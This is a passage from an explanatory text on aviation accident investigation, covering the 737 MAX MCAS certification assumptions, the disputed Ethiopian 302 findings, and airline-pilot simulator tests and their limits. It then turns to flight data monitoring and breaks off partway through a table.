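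Boeing could argue that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because they already had a procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, one that moves without a command. Whatever the cause, the procedure ends with using the cutout switches. But it was written for continuous movement, while MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed and waited five seconds before it could act again. Automatic trim is also a normal part of flying a 737. On flight 610 the stabiliser made several automatic nose-down movements of a second or two while the flaps were extended and MCAS could not act. These presumably came from the ordinary speed trim system, which MCAS extended. A pilot used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself would have had less reason to be alarmed when MCAS turned it.

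The aircraft also lacked a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The House Transportation Committee traced how Boeing came to deliver aircraft with this fault. A working alert would have pointed the crew and the engineers towards the sensor, though it would not have explained MCAS.

The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA's order of 7 November 2018, which required airlines to add to the flight manual a description of what a false angle-of-attack reading could do, including repeated nose-down trim. The order also instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The copilot's suggestion on Ethiopian 302 is consistent with both this material and earlier training in the runaway stabiliser procedure, so it may have come from either.

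### What Boeing assumed that pilots would do

To certify a design, a manufacturer has to list the ways in which each system could fail and classify how serious each failure would be. The classification depends partly on what the pilots are likely to do about it. The NTSB examined Boeing's analysis of unintended MCAS activation and reported four assumptions, which Boeing used for all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
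- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration.
- Pilots would follow the memory procedures in which they had been trained.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing used them to classify unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. The two higher categories are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, so a "catastrophic" classification would have prevented MCAS from depending on one sensor.

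The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. If any given crew had been 95% likely to respond as assumed, the probability that none of the three would do so was about one in 8,000. This figure should not be taken literally, because investigators looked at these flights only after a crash and might never have heard about a crew that dealt with the fault at once. The flights are still strong evidence against treating the assumed response as nearly certain.

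The captain of Lion Air 610 did respond as the third assumption predicts, relieving the control forces by trimming more than 20 times. This may have made the problem harder to recognise, because each input appeared to work. The captain of Ethiopian 302 mostly pulled against the force instead of trimming. US rules allow for a pull of up to 75 pounds with two hands for a short time, but only 10 pounds for a long time. By the end, the pilots on both flights were pulling harder than the short-term limit.

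### The simulator tests before certification

Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation with pilots in an engineering simulator. The simulated stabiliser moved at the same speed, and for the same length of time, as it would have under MCAS. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose go down.

Boeing simulated the stabilizer movement without simulating a cause. It told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. This is a defensible way to classify a hazard when the failure has no other symptoms, but a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude messages. The test pilots had only one abnormal event to deal with, while the airline pilots had several, and the most conspicuous pointed to a stall or faulty instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not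 adequately considered how this combination could affect the crew's response.

The tests did not cover repeated activations either. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance when it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots tried the new version in the simulator, and Boeing kept the same classification.

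The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". This result should have raised doubts about the assumed response, but according to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA about it. The committee gave the assumed response time as four seconds, probably because it counted one second for recognising the problem and three for reacting.

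The delay matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser quickly. In the version Boeing delivered, a pilot who reacted after three seconds would have had to correct about 0.8 degrees of stabiliser movement. After ten seconds, MCAS would have completed a full activation of about 2.5 degrees.

One slow response does not establish how long pilots usually take, and the 2012 version of MCAS differed from the final one. The committee's majority staff also wrote the report during a political inquiry. The result was still a relevant warning, because a test pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong, and a line pilot on a routine flight would probably respond more slowly.

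### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

The EAIB published its final report in December 2022. It gave the most probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, and listed reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had played this part but objected that the EAIB had written too little about the crew.

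Annex 13 gives countries that take part in an investigation the right to have their comments appended to the final report. The EAIB did not append the final comments of the NTSB or the BEA. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own, as AirInsight reported, and the BEA published its comments in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

#### What the recordings settle

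Even the role of MCAS is an inference, though a very secure one. No FDR parameter shows whether MCAS is active, so analysts identified it from the circumstances. The autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a flight control computer was commanding nose-down trim at 0.27 degrees per second. The later activations came five seconds after the captain stopped trimming.

The FDR does not record the position of the cutout switches. It records the computer's trim commands whatever position the switches are in, but it records the pilots' electric trim commands only if both switches are in the normal position. At 05:40:43 the computer commanded nose-down trim and the stabiliser did not move, so at least one switch was in the cutout position. The FDR recorded two short pilot trim inputs near the end, so both switches were back in the normal position by then.

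They do not show why. The captain had said the pitch was "not enough", and at 05:43:08 he said "Put them up". The cutout switches are up in their normal position, so he may have been asking the copilot to restore electric trim after the hand wheel had failed. He may instead have meant the nose or the controls. The FAA had ordered crews to leave the switches alone, but a pilot who could no longer hold the nose up may have seen no alternative.

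#### The first minute

The sharpest disagreement is about the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. The BEA argued the stick shaker required the crew to follow the stall recovery procedure, which is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, and lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA saw this as a possible sign of rapidly increasing stress. It also thought the copilot, who had about 300 hours of flight experience, was overwhelmed from the start.

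The recordings support the BEA on what the crew did but are less clear about what the crew saw. The BEA calculated, and confirmed in Boeing's engineering simulator, that the "IAS DISAGREE" message about airspeed would have appeared on both screens five seconds after the stick shaker started. The FDR does not store this message, and Aviation Week reported that whether it appeared became part of the dispute. Neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA concluded that the crew had most probably not seen it, but they would also have said nothing if it had never been displayed. There is no such doubt about Lion Air 610, because the copilot read the message aloud.

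The BEA's own account also helps explain the crew's difficulty. One procedure called for lowering the nose. The airspeed message would have come seconds later, and its procedure called for a nose-up attitude of 10 degrees and a specific thrust setting. A crew with a false stall warning would have had to choose between them less than a minute after take-off. The NTSB had described this problem of competing alerts in 2019.

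#### Thrust and speed

The crew never reduced thrust. The high speed increased the forces on the column and the hand wheel, and the BEA wanted the report to list this as a contributing factor. Recovery became harder and eventually impossible with the thrust at its take-off setting, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

This part of the accident resembles the autothrottle cases at Amsterdam and San Francisco. The false reading had also corrupted the data that the autothrottle needed to reduce thrust for the climb. The mode display continued to show "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", and there was no separate alert. The BEA thought it highly probable that the crew had not identified this. The captain said "speed" after the overspeed warning started, so he was aware of the speed then. The recordings do not show whether he expected the autothrottle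 to deal with it or was too busy pulling on the control column to move the thrust levers.

#### Bird or defect

The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The EAIB blamed production defects, while the NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had probably hit it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The FDR shows that the sensor's reading went from about 36 to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, and that an anti-ice warning came on within a few seconds. The sensor's manufacturer concluded from wind tunnel tests and modelling that only an impact could explain the data, because it would have broken off the vane and cut the wires of its heater. The impact explanation is better supported, although the manufacturer had an interest in it and the recorder could not register a bird directly.

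#### Which account is better?

The two sides partly disagreed about what belongs in a statement of cause. The crew's early mistakes would probably not have killed anyone without MCAS, but the same crew might have survived MCAS if they had used lower thrust and more trim. Both claims can be true, and an inquiry meant only to prevent accidents has reason to report both.

By that standard, the BEA was right that the final report left out useful lessons. One concerned the airline's reliance on a document system called Logipad to tell its pilots about MCAS, because the system could not show whether they had read and understood the material. The BEA also regretted that the EAIB had removed passages showing the copilot's difficulties from the published CVR transcript. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, accepted Boeing's responsibility for the accidents but called the Ethiopian report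 "deeply flawed", according to AviationPros.

The BEA judged the crew against procedures when it cited "inadequate actions", but the NTSB had already found that Boeing's expectations of crews facing such a failure were unrealistic. The recordings can show that a pilot left out a step, but to decide whether most pilots would have done the same, investigators would have needed to test other crews on the same failure, with all its alerts.

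### Changes to the certification rules

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure could produce, and to require the same for other airliners. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts come at once. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that Indonesia's final report repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 of its own.

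The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after tests that included airline crews. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It activates only once per high angle-of-attack event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. With these changes, safety depends much less on the crew diagnosing a problem quickly.

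Congress addressed the underlying assumptions through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It told the FAA to require safety assessments that consider "realistic pilot response times" for significant changes to an existing airliner design. Manufacturers would also have to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind those assessments. Congress gave the FAA two years to issue the new rules.

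It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must fit both to older MAXs within three years of the certification of the MAX 10, the largest version.

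In August 2024 the FAA issued a general revision of its rules on system safety assessments, much of which came from proposals made long before the MAX. The revised rules require systems to give pilots the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and to alert them if the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles. The rules do not prescribe a response time or a standard test with line pilots, so a manufacturer still has to justify its own assumptions, and the FAA has to judge them.

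The revised rules apply to new certification projects. Regulators approved nearly all the airliners flying in 2026 under the older rules. Those rules let manufacturers assume the crew would respond correctly, without testing that assumption against everything the crew would see and hear.

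## Simulator tests with airline pilots

A flight simulator would let investigators compare the Ethiopian Airlines crew with other crews facing the same failure. They could also stop the simulated flight halfway and ask the pilots what they think the automation is doing, which is impossible with an accident flight.

Simulator tests follow two main designs. In a *re-enactment*, investigators reproduce the conditions of one accident and see how other pilots cope with them. In a *controlled experiment*, researchers vary one condition, such as whether a failure comes as a surprise, and measure the effect. Researchers usually don't design these experiments around a particular accident, but the results can help explain why pilots miss or misread what the automation is doing.

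### How to re-enact an accident

Investigators can use the FDR to find the aircraft's altitude, speed and configuration just before the failure, and add its weight and the weather. They then program the failure, ideally at its source, so that it sets off all the same alerts. Boeing did not simulate the failure this way when it tested MCAS before certification.

The crews should resemble the accident crew in training and experience, and they should not know that a failure is coming. Investigators might tell them that the session is a trial of a new checklist. Even so, each crew can usually provide only one good result, because after one strange failure the pilots will be watching for another.

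It also helps to decide in advance what would count as repeating the accident crew's error, because an investigator who defines "too slow" after seeing the results can make almost any crew look typical or incompetent. After the session, investigators can interview the pilots before anyone tells them what went wrong, which avoids some of the memory problems that affected the Asiana 214 testimony.

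Official re-enactments rarely meet all these conditions. Some have a narrower purpose, such as testing whether an aircraft could have reached a runway, and investigators may use pilots who know exactly what will happen.

### US Airways 1549: a briefing and a 35-second delay

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The investigation shows unusually clearly how forewarning can distort a simulator test, although misunderstanding of the automation was not central to the accident.

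In April 2009 the NTSB took a group from Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union, the BEA and elsewhere to Toulouse to test whether the aircraft could have glided to LaGuardia or to Teterboro, a nearby airport in New Jersey. The group programmed the simulators with the accident flight's weight, winds and temperature and reproduced its path up to the loss of thrust. The pilots knew the whole scenario beforehand. They made 20 attempts starting just before the bird strike, and the group discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults.

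| Attempt | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, turn after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Pilots who turned immediately reached a runway in eight of 15 runs. These runs alone do not show that the captain gave up a roughly even chance of landing at an airport because, as the NTSB pointed out, an immediate turn left no time to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do. The 35-second delay was meant to allow for this, and the one pilot who turned after it did not reach the runway.

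The single failed run could easily have been chance, since pilots aiming for runway 13 failed twice in seven attempts even with an immediate turn. The loss of height is a better argument, because the accident aircraft fell from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB endorsed the captain's decision to ditch.

The same group also tested an assumption used to certify the A320 for ditching, that the aircraft would meet the water on a path about half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees below horizontal. The accident captain's path, at 3.4 degrees, was within the range that these prepared pilots achieved. In the remaining simulator run, an Airbus test pilot came in shallower than the assumed angle by levelling off a few feet above the water at high speed and waiting for the aircraft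 to settle.

The simulator pilots were forewarned and the accident crew was not, so the eight successful landings are less relevant to the accident. But the forewarning makes the ditching result more convincing, because even pilots who had prepared for the manoeuvre usually could not fly it as the certification assumed.

In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all hydraulic power to its flight controls and crash-landed at Sioux City. In an NTSB re-enactment, line captains, training pilots and test pilots tried to fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator, using engine thrust to steer. They knew about the failure and still could not control the landing reliably, which is good evidence that the accident crew could not have been expected to do better.

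### The 737 MAX tests with line pilots

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing and the FAA tested its redesigned software in simulators with airline pilots, who also had revised checklists. The tests could show whether line pilots understood the failures that remained possible, but not how an ordinary crew would have coped with the original MCAS, because both the software and the checklists had changed.

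The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test with four crews, three from US airlines and one from abroad. Each crew had a captain and a first officer. Boeing selected seven failures that crews might find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted the selection:

- a small error in one angle-of-attack sensor, below the 5.5-degree difference at which the new software shuts MCAS off
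- a 40-degree error in one sensor
- the loss of a sensor's vane just after the nose lifted for take-off
- a false Mach number during a go-around
- a false reading of the aircraft's pitch
- a wrong trim command from a flight control computer with the autopilot on, together with a fault in the monitoring software
- the same computer failure with a pilot flying by hand

Nobody told the crews to perform particular actions. Observers assessed whether the pilots could detect and manage the failures, what mistakes they made and how heavy their workload was. Each crew faced at least four of the seven failures, partly because session time was limited and partly to avoid giving one crew several problems with similar symptoms. If each crew faced exactly four, only about two crews on average saw each failure.

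The FAA's summary gives no date, but its description matches tests held in December 2019. The crews in those tests came from American Airlines, United, Southwest and Aeromexico, according to Claims Journal (2020), which reported on a letter the FAA sent to Boeing in February 2020. None of the crews lost the aircraft, but they failed to finish emergency checklists connected with MCAS and had difficulty with procedures for failed sensors and false speed and altitude readings. Some were confused about how the autopilot behaved, and the warnings distracted them. The crews had already taken extra training that Boeing proposed.

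*Pilot procedure confusion adds new complication to 737 Max return*, published by The Air Current, reports that more than half of the pilots responded with the wrong procedures, according to one person briefed on the results. There were eight pilots, so at least five did so. If it was exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among all MAX pilots is about 24% to 91%. Even this range is too narrow, because two pilots in the same cockpit influence each other. The result is still informative, since these crews had recent training and knew that they were taking part in a test of the MAX.

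Boeing maintained that the tests had gone well, and the FAA wrote in its summary that they validated Boeing's analysis. Both statements are consistent with the reported mistakes if the aim was an aircraft that could tolerate a wrong procedure. A crew can pick the wrong checklist and still land safely, but a safe landing does not show that the crew understood the failure, as was already clear from the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash.

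Boeing representatives told Senate Commerce Committee staff in May 2019 that the crashes would probably never have happened with US-trained pilots. Three of the four crews in the December sessions were American, so the results give little support to the idea that American training would have made the right response obvious. The sessions were not a fair test of Boeing's claim, however, because they used different software and had only one foreign crew for comparison.

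#### What changed after the tests

In March 2019, before the software was final, an FAA board had compared an early redesign of the MAX with the older 737 in simulators. It found no difference in handling and concluded that pilots needed only ground training. The comparison covered how the aircraft flew, but the airline crews' mistakes were in recognising a failure and choosing a procedure. In January 2020, Boeing dropped its long-held position that existing 737 pilots did not need simulator training for the MAX.

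A larger evaluation at London Gatwick in September 2020 involved regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union, and airline pilots of varied experience from all four places. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the regulators identified three parts of the unreliable airspeed checklist that might need refinement and concluded that MAX pilots needed simulator sessions. The FAA's accounts give the conclusions but not how many crews made which mistakes, so researchers cannot use them to estimate an error rate.

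The resulting training deals more directly with what the accident crews faced. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) requires scenarios in which one malfunction sets off several alerts and the pilots must decide what to do first. Pilots must also practise using electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before they use the cutout switches, a step the Ethiopian crew had not fully completed.

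Tests with forewarned pilots are adequate for some questions. The FAA considered letting pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, and six of its own pilots tested the idea in 42 cases. They could eventually reach the right breaker, but not with their seat belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling a nearby breaker by mistake silenced the shaker but caused other problems that were hard to identify. The FAA rejected the idea. The pilots' reach would have been the same in a real emergency, so the result did not depend on surprise.

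#### Coached pilots and reaction times

Reaction times depend heavily on surprise. In December 2020 the Senate committee's Republican staff reported a whistleblower's allegation that Boeing officials had coached FAA test pilots before a simulator test of the MAX. The officials allegedly told them to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switch on the control wheel. A pilot then reacted in about four seconds, the time Boeing had assumed, according to VOA. Another pilot took about 16 seconds in a separate test.

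The committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing had set out to confirm the old assumption. The FAA responded that the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. Press accounts disagree on when the test took place. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing inappropriately coached FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020) gives July 2019, while VOA gives 2020. If the allegation is true, the four-second result shows how fast a pilot can press a switch when told which one, and has almost no bearing on how long a line pilot would take to recognise the problem.

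Another whistleblower, an FAA safety inspector, had simulated runaway stabiliser failures for several randomly selected crews during ordinary training on the previous generation of 737s, and told the committee that the assumed reaction time was unrealistic. This was a better method because random selection prevents anyone from choosing the best crews, although pilots in training still expect something to fail.

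There was no standard way to run such tests. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB cited this finding in 2019 when it asked for validated methods. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) examined how regulators could use the recommendations made after the MAX accidents, including those on pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots.

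### Experiments on mode awareness

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tested 20 experienced Boeing 737-300 pilots in a simulator. The pilots generally managed routine tasks but had more trouble with the automation in unusual situations where time was short. When they had to abandon a take-off at low speed, most did not disconnect the autothrottle, which could have pushed the thrust levers forward again after the pilot had closed them.

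Some pilots can explain automation logic when asked but fail to apply it in flight, which psychologists call *inert knowledge*. Even if a surviving pilot describes a mode correctly in an interview, investigators do not know whether the pilot recalled it during the accident.

In a later study, published in 2000, Sarter and Woods tested 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. Pilots also had more opportunities to err by intervening late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's systems acted more independently of the pilots and affected one another more.

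#### What eye tracking adds

A flight recorder captures little evidence about a pilot who does nothing, but an eye tracker can at least show where the pilot was looking. In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, who each flew a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements and tested their understanding of the automation.

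The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active or to notice changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode display but did not work out what the label meant for the aircraft's path. The researchers blamed both poor feedback from the automation and gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

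This experimental evidence supports distinguishing what a pilot noticed from what the pilot believed. Mumaw and Billman warned in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it.

In a 2006 study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, airline crews in a simulator seldom followed the procedures for checking and calling out mode changes, but this did not seem to make their flights less safe. They kept track of the automation in other ways, such as watching what the aircraft did. An investigator who finds that an accident crew did not call out a mode should be cautious about treating the omission as the cause, since many crews on uneventful flights may also skip the callouts.

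Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. This weakens the assumption that a second pilot is an independent check, because both may be looking away from the same instrument. It may also help explain how three pilots at Amsterdam missed the same falling speed.

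Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, found that the pilots who succeeded at a set of challenges shifted their gaze to whichever display was most relevant. They questioned how far trainers could specify the right pattern of glances in advance. Pilots have to know what kind of problem they face before they can tell which display is relevant, so a faulty mental model could lead them to look at the wrong one.

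Researchers can learn more accurately what pilots believe by asking them during a simulated flight. In a method developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, they stop the simulator at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and question the pilots. They might ask which mode is active and what the aircraft will do at the selected altitude. Pilots answer before they know the outcome, so hindsight cannot distort their answers. However, the questions interrupt the flight, and pilots may learn from them what to watch when it resumes.

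### Startle and surprise

Accident reports often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably. Annemarie Landman and colleagues distinguished them in a 2017 model of how pilots respond to unexpected events. Startle is a brief bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it can last until the person finds an explanation that fits. The pilot flying Air France 447 may have been startled when the autopilot disconnected, but a reflex lasting seconds could not explain four minutes of mostly nose-up inputs, while surprise could have lasted much longer.

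In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how expectation affects pilots' responses to emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots practise regularly: a stall, wind shear at low altitude and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the emergencies took the familiar form. When the emergencies were unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from one pilot to another.

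Because the same pilots flew under both conditions, a difference in ability between two groups cannot explain the result. The pilots knew the procedures but had much less practice at recognising when one applied. This counts against one of Boeing's assumptions for the MAX, that trained crews would follow memorised procedures. A training record can show that a pilot performed a procedure correctly in a predictable exercise, but not that the pilot would have recognised the need for it.

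Landman and colleagues found a similar result for stalls in another study published in 2017. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

The following year, Landman and colleagues published a study comparing two ways of training for surprises. Ten pilots practised responding to failures in varied and unpredictable scenarios, while another ten practised in a predictable way. All 20 then faced an unfamiliar failure without warning, and the pilots with the unpredictable training applied what they had learned more successfully. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how airlines train pilots rather than from a fixed limit on human performance.

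These experiments make it more plausible that surprise affected the crew of Air France 447. They cannot show that surprise caused any particular stick movement, because pilots responded to the same unexpected event in many different ways.

### Why a simulator may give the wrong answer

Pilots go to simulators to practise emergencies, so they expect one. In service, they may fly for years without a serious failure. Researchers can disguise the purpose of a session or begin with a long uneventful flight, but they cannot reproduce those years of routine flying. Pilots therefore probably respond faster and are better prepared in a simulator than they would be in service.

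Researchers can add noise, motion and time pressure to a simulator test, and pilots may worry about their reputation, but they know they are physically safe. Fear of dying could narrow a pilot's attention or interfere with thinking, but it could also make a pilot try harder than a volunteer in a simulator would. Its effect is therefore harder to predict than that of forewarning.

The simulator may also be wrong. Its software calculates how the aircraft should respond, mostly from flight-test data, and engineers have to extrapolate for conditions that are unsafe to test in flight. The stall on Air France 447 went far outside the range in which airlines then trained. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls, using simulators with improved models, but these models still do not cover every condition. In the MAX review, the FAA accepted analysis in place of flight tests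 for some slow stalls at light weight and low altitude, because the test flights would have been unsafe.

A simulator with poor fidelity can give wrong results even on simple questions. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that MAX simulators had not correctly reproduced some conditions, including the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed. A crew in such a simulator might have trimmed by hand with little effort, which would have made the Ethiopian pilots' failure to do so look like incompetence. The FAA later used flight tests to check the forces and a mock-up of the wheels to measure how hard pilots could turn them.

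The pilots who take part may not be typical either. Volunteers may be more interested in automation, or more confident, than other pilots. Airlines may prefer to send crews who will make a good impression. Recent training can also affect how pilots perform. The first officer of US Airways 1549 said he immediately recognised which checklist he needed because he had just completed his training. A sample of pilots straight out of training might have made his quick response look normal.

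Some simulator results are still useful despite these flaws, because investigators can often tell which way a flaw biases the result. Forewarning and recent training, for example, usually help pilots read modes correctly. If pilots who have had both still misread a mode, the problem is probably at least as common in service. Investigators learn much less from a test in which every pilot reads the mode correctly.

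### What twelve crews can show

Better simulators cannot make up for small samples. If investigators re-enact an accident with 12 crews and none of them repeats the accident crew's error, the sample is still too small to show that the error was very unusual.

Let *r* be the true proportion of crews who would make the error. If the crews are a random sample and do not influence one another, the chance that none of the 12 makes it is:

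(1 − *r*)¹²

If *r* is 20%, this is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Seeing no errors would be somewhat lucky, but hardly extraordinary. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level, the investigators set the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *r*)¹² = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The true rate could therefore be as high as 22%. Twelve perfect results do not rule out an error that more than one crew in five would make, which would be a serious design problem. To bring the limit below 5%, investigators would need 59 crews with no errors. If only two crews saw a failure, as was probably the case for some failures in the MAX tests, the limit is 78% even when neither crew makes an error.

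Positive results are more useful. If three of the 12 crews repeat the error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, but the investigators know that the error was not unique to the accident crew. This can be enough to justify changing the design, although a test in which no crew repeats the error cannot justify leaving the design unchanged.

Investigators could learn more from a small sample by recording the steps that lead to an error as well as the error itself. For example, none of the 12 crews might crash, but seven might misunderstand the mode and then notice the falling speed in time. A test that counted only crashes would miss those seven misunderstandings.

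### From other crews to the accident crew

If a re-enactment of the Amsterdam accident found that 10 of 12 crews took "RETARD" to mean the harmless descent mode, it would be more plausible that the Turkish Airlines crew had done the same. But the accident crew might never have read the label, and the recordings would be the same in either case. The BEA faced a similar limit when it used real flights, rather than a simulator, to examine what another crew would have done on Air France 447.

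A low error rate in simulator tests does not show that the accident crew avoided the error, because accidents are not a random sample of flights. If a sensor fails on 1,000 flights, for example, and 2% of crews respond by pulling the nose up and holding it there, 20 crews will make that error. If those 20 crash and the rest recover, every crash will involve the error. Yet a re-enactment with 12 crews has a 78% chance of including none that make it, so investigators could wrongly conclude that crews do not respond that way.

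A simulator test can help show whether a misreading is common, but not whether it happened on the accident flight. For that, investigators need evidence from the flight itself, such as a remark or a control input that makes sense only if the pilot held the mistaken belief. But when most crews in a test misread the same display, the manufacturer has enough reason to change it, even if nobody learns what the accident crew believed.

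## Routine flight data, incident reports and surveys

A simulator test may involve a dozen crews, while Air France alone was making about 350,000 flights a year around the time it lost Flight 447. If crews often misunderstand a particular automation mode, some must do so on ordinary flights and recover. Airlines can search for these cases in routine flight data and pilots' incident reports, and researchers can survey pilots.

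### How flight data monitoring works

After a flight, the airline copies the data from the quick access recorder, sometimes over a wireless link. Software then searches the data for *threshold events*, in which a value goes beyond a limit the airline has set. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists examples, including an unusually high or low pitch rate on take-off and a loss of height just afterwards.

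Most limits depend on the circumstances. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), covers offshore helicopters and gives a high rate of descent as an example of a severe event if it happens below 500 feet. EASA advises operators to set limits that catch flights outside normal practice, as well as those serious enough to report. An analyst then checks that each event is genuine, because a faulty sensor's readings can also cross a limit.

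The airline also keeps some measurements from every flight so it can analyse trends. For example, if crews at one airport extend the flaps slightly later each month, the airline can see the average change even if no single flight crosses a limit.

The analysts usually do not know who was flying. A *gatekeeper*, often a union-approved pilot, can match a flight to its crew and ask them in confidence what happened. At Air France, a 1974 agreement with the staff's professional bodies sets the conditions for lifting anonymity and bars the airline from using the data to monitor individual pilots.

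### Where monitoring is mandatory

ICAO's standards require flight data monitoring for airliners above 27,000 kilograms, which covers every Airbus and Boeing jet in this account but not some smaller turboprops. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* applies the same limit in Britain and requires the programme to be non-punitive. Uganda's regulator, UCAA, also uses this limit. In the United States monitoring is voluntary, but most large airlines have a programme, usually called flight operational quality assurance.

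The EU requires flight data monitoring for commercial aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms and for some offshore helicopters. But the existing guidance sets no minimum standard for collecting or analysing the data and no minimum list of risks to cover, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). The new conditions EASA published in December 2025 take effect two years later.

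An offshore helicopter operator with 20 or more aircraft should have valid data from at least 80% of its flights. The software should process most flights within 22 days, and analysts should check most of the serious events within another 15. An operator that meets both targets could still take 37 days to confirm an event. By then the CVR will have overwritten the crew's conversation, and the pilots may have flown dozens of similar flights.

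The new helicopter guidance lists four areas of risk that monitoring should cover: loss of control, collision with terrain, collision with an obstacle, and leaving the landing area. Misunderstood automation is not a separate area, but EASA gives "incorrect autopilot mode engaged" as an example of a type of incident that recorded data could help explain.

### What a surprise might look like in the data

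No parameter records surprise, so an analyst has to infer it from what the pilots did next.

| Pattern in the data | Possible surprise | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot selects a mode and cancels it within seconds | The mode did something the pilot did not expect | A controller changed an instruction |
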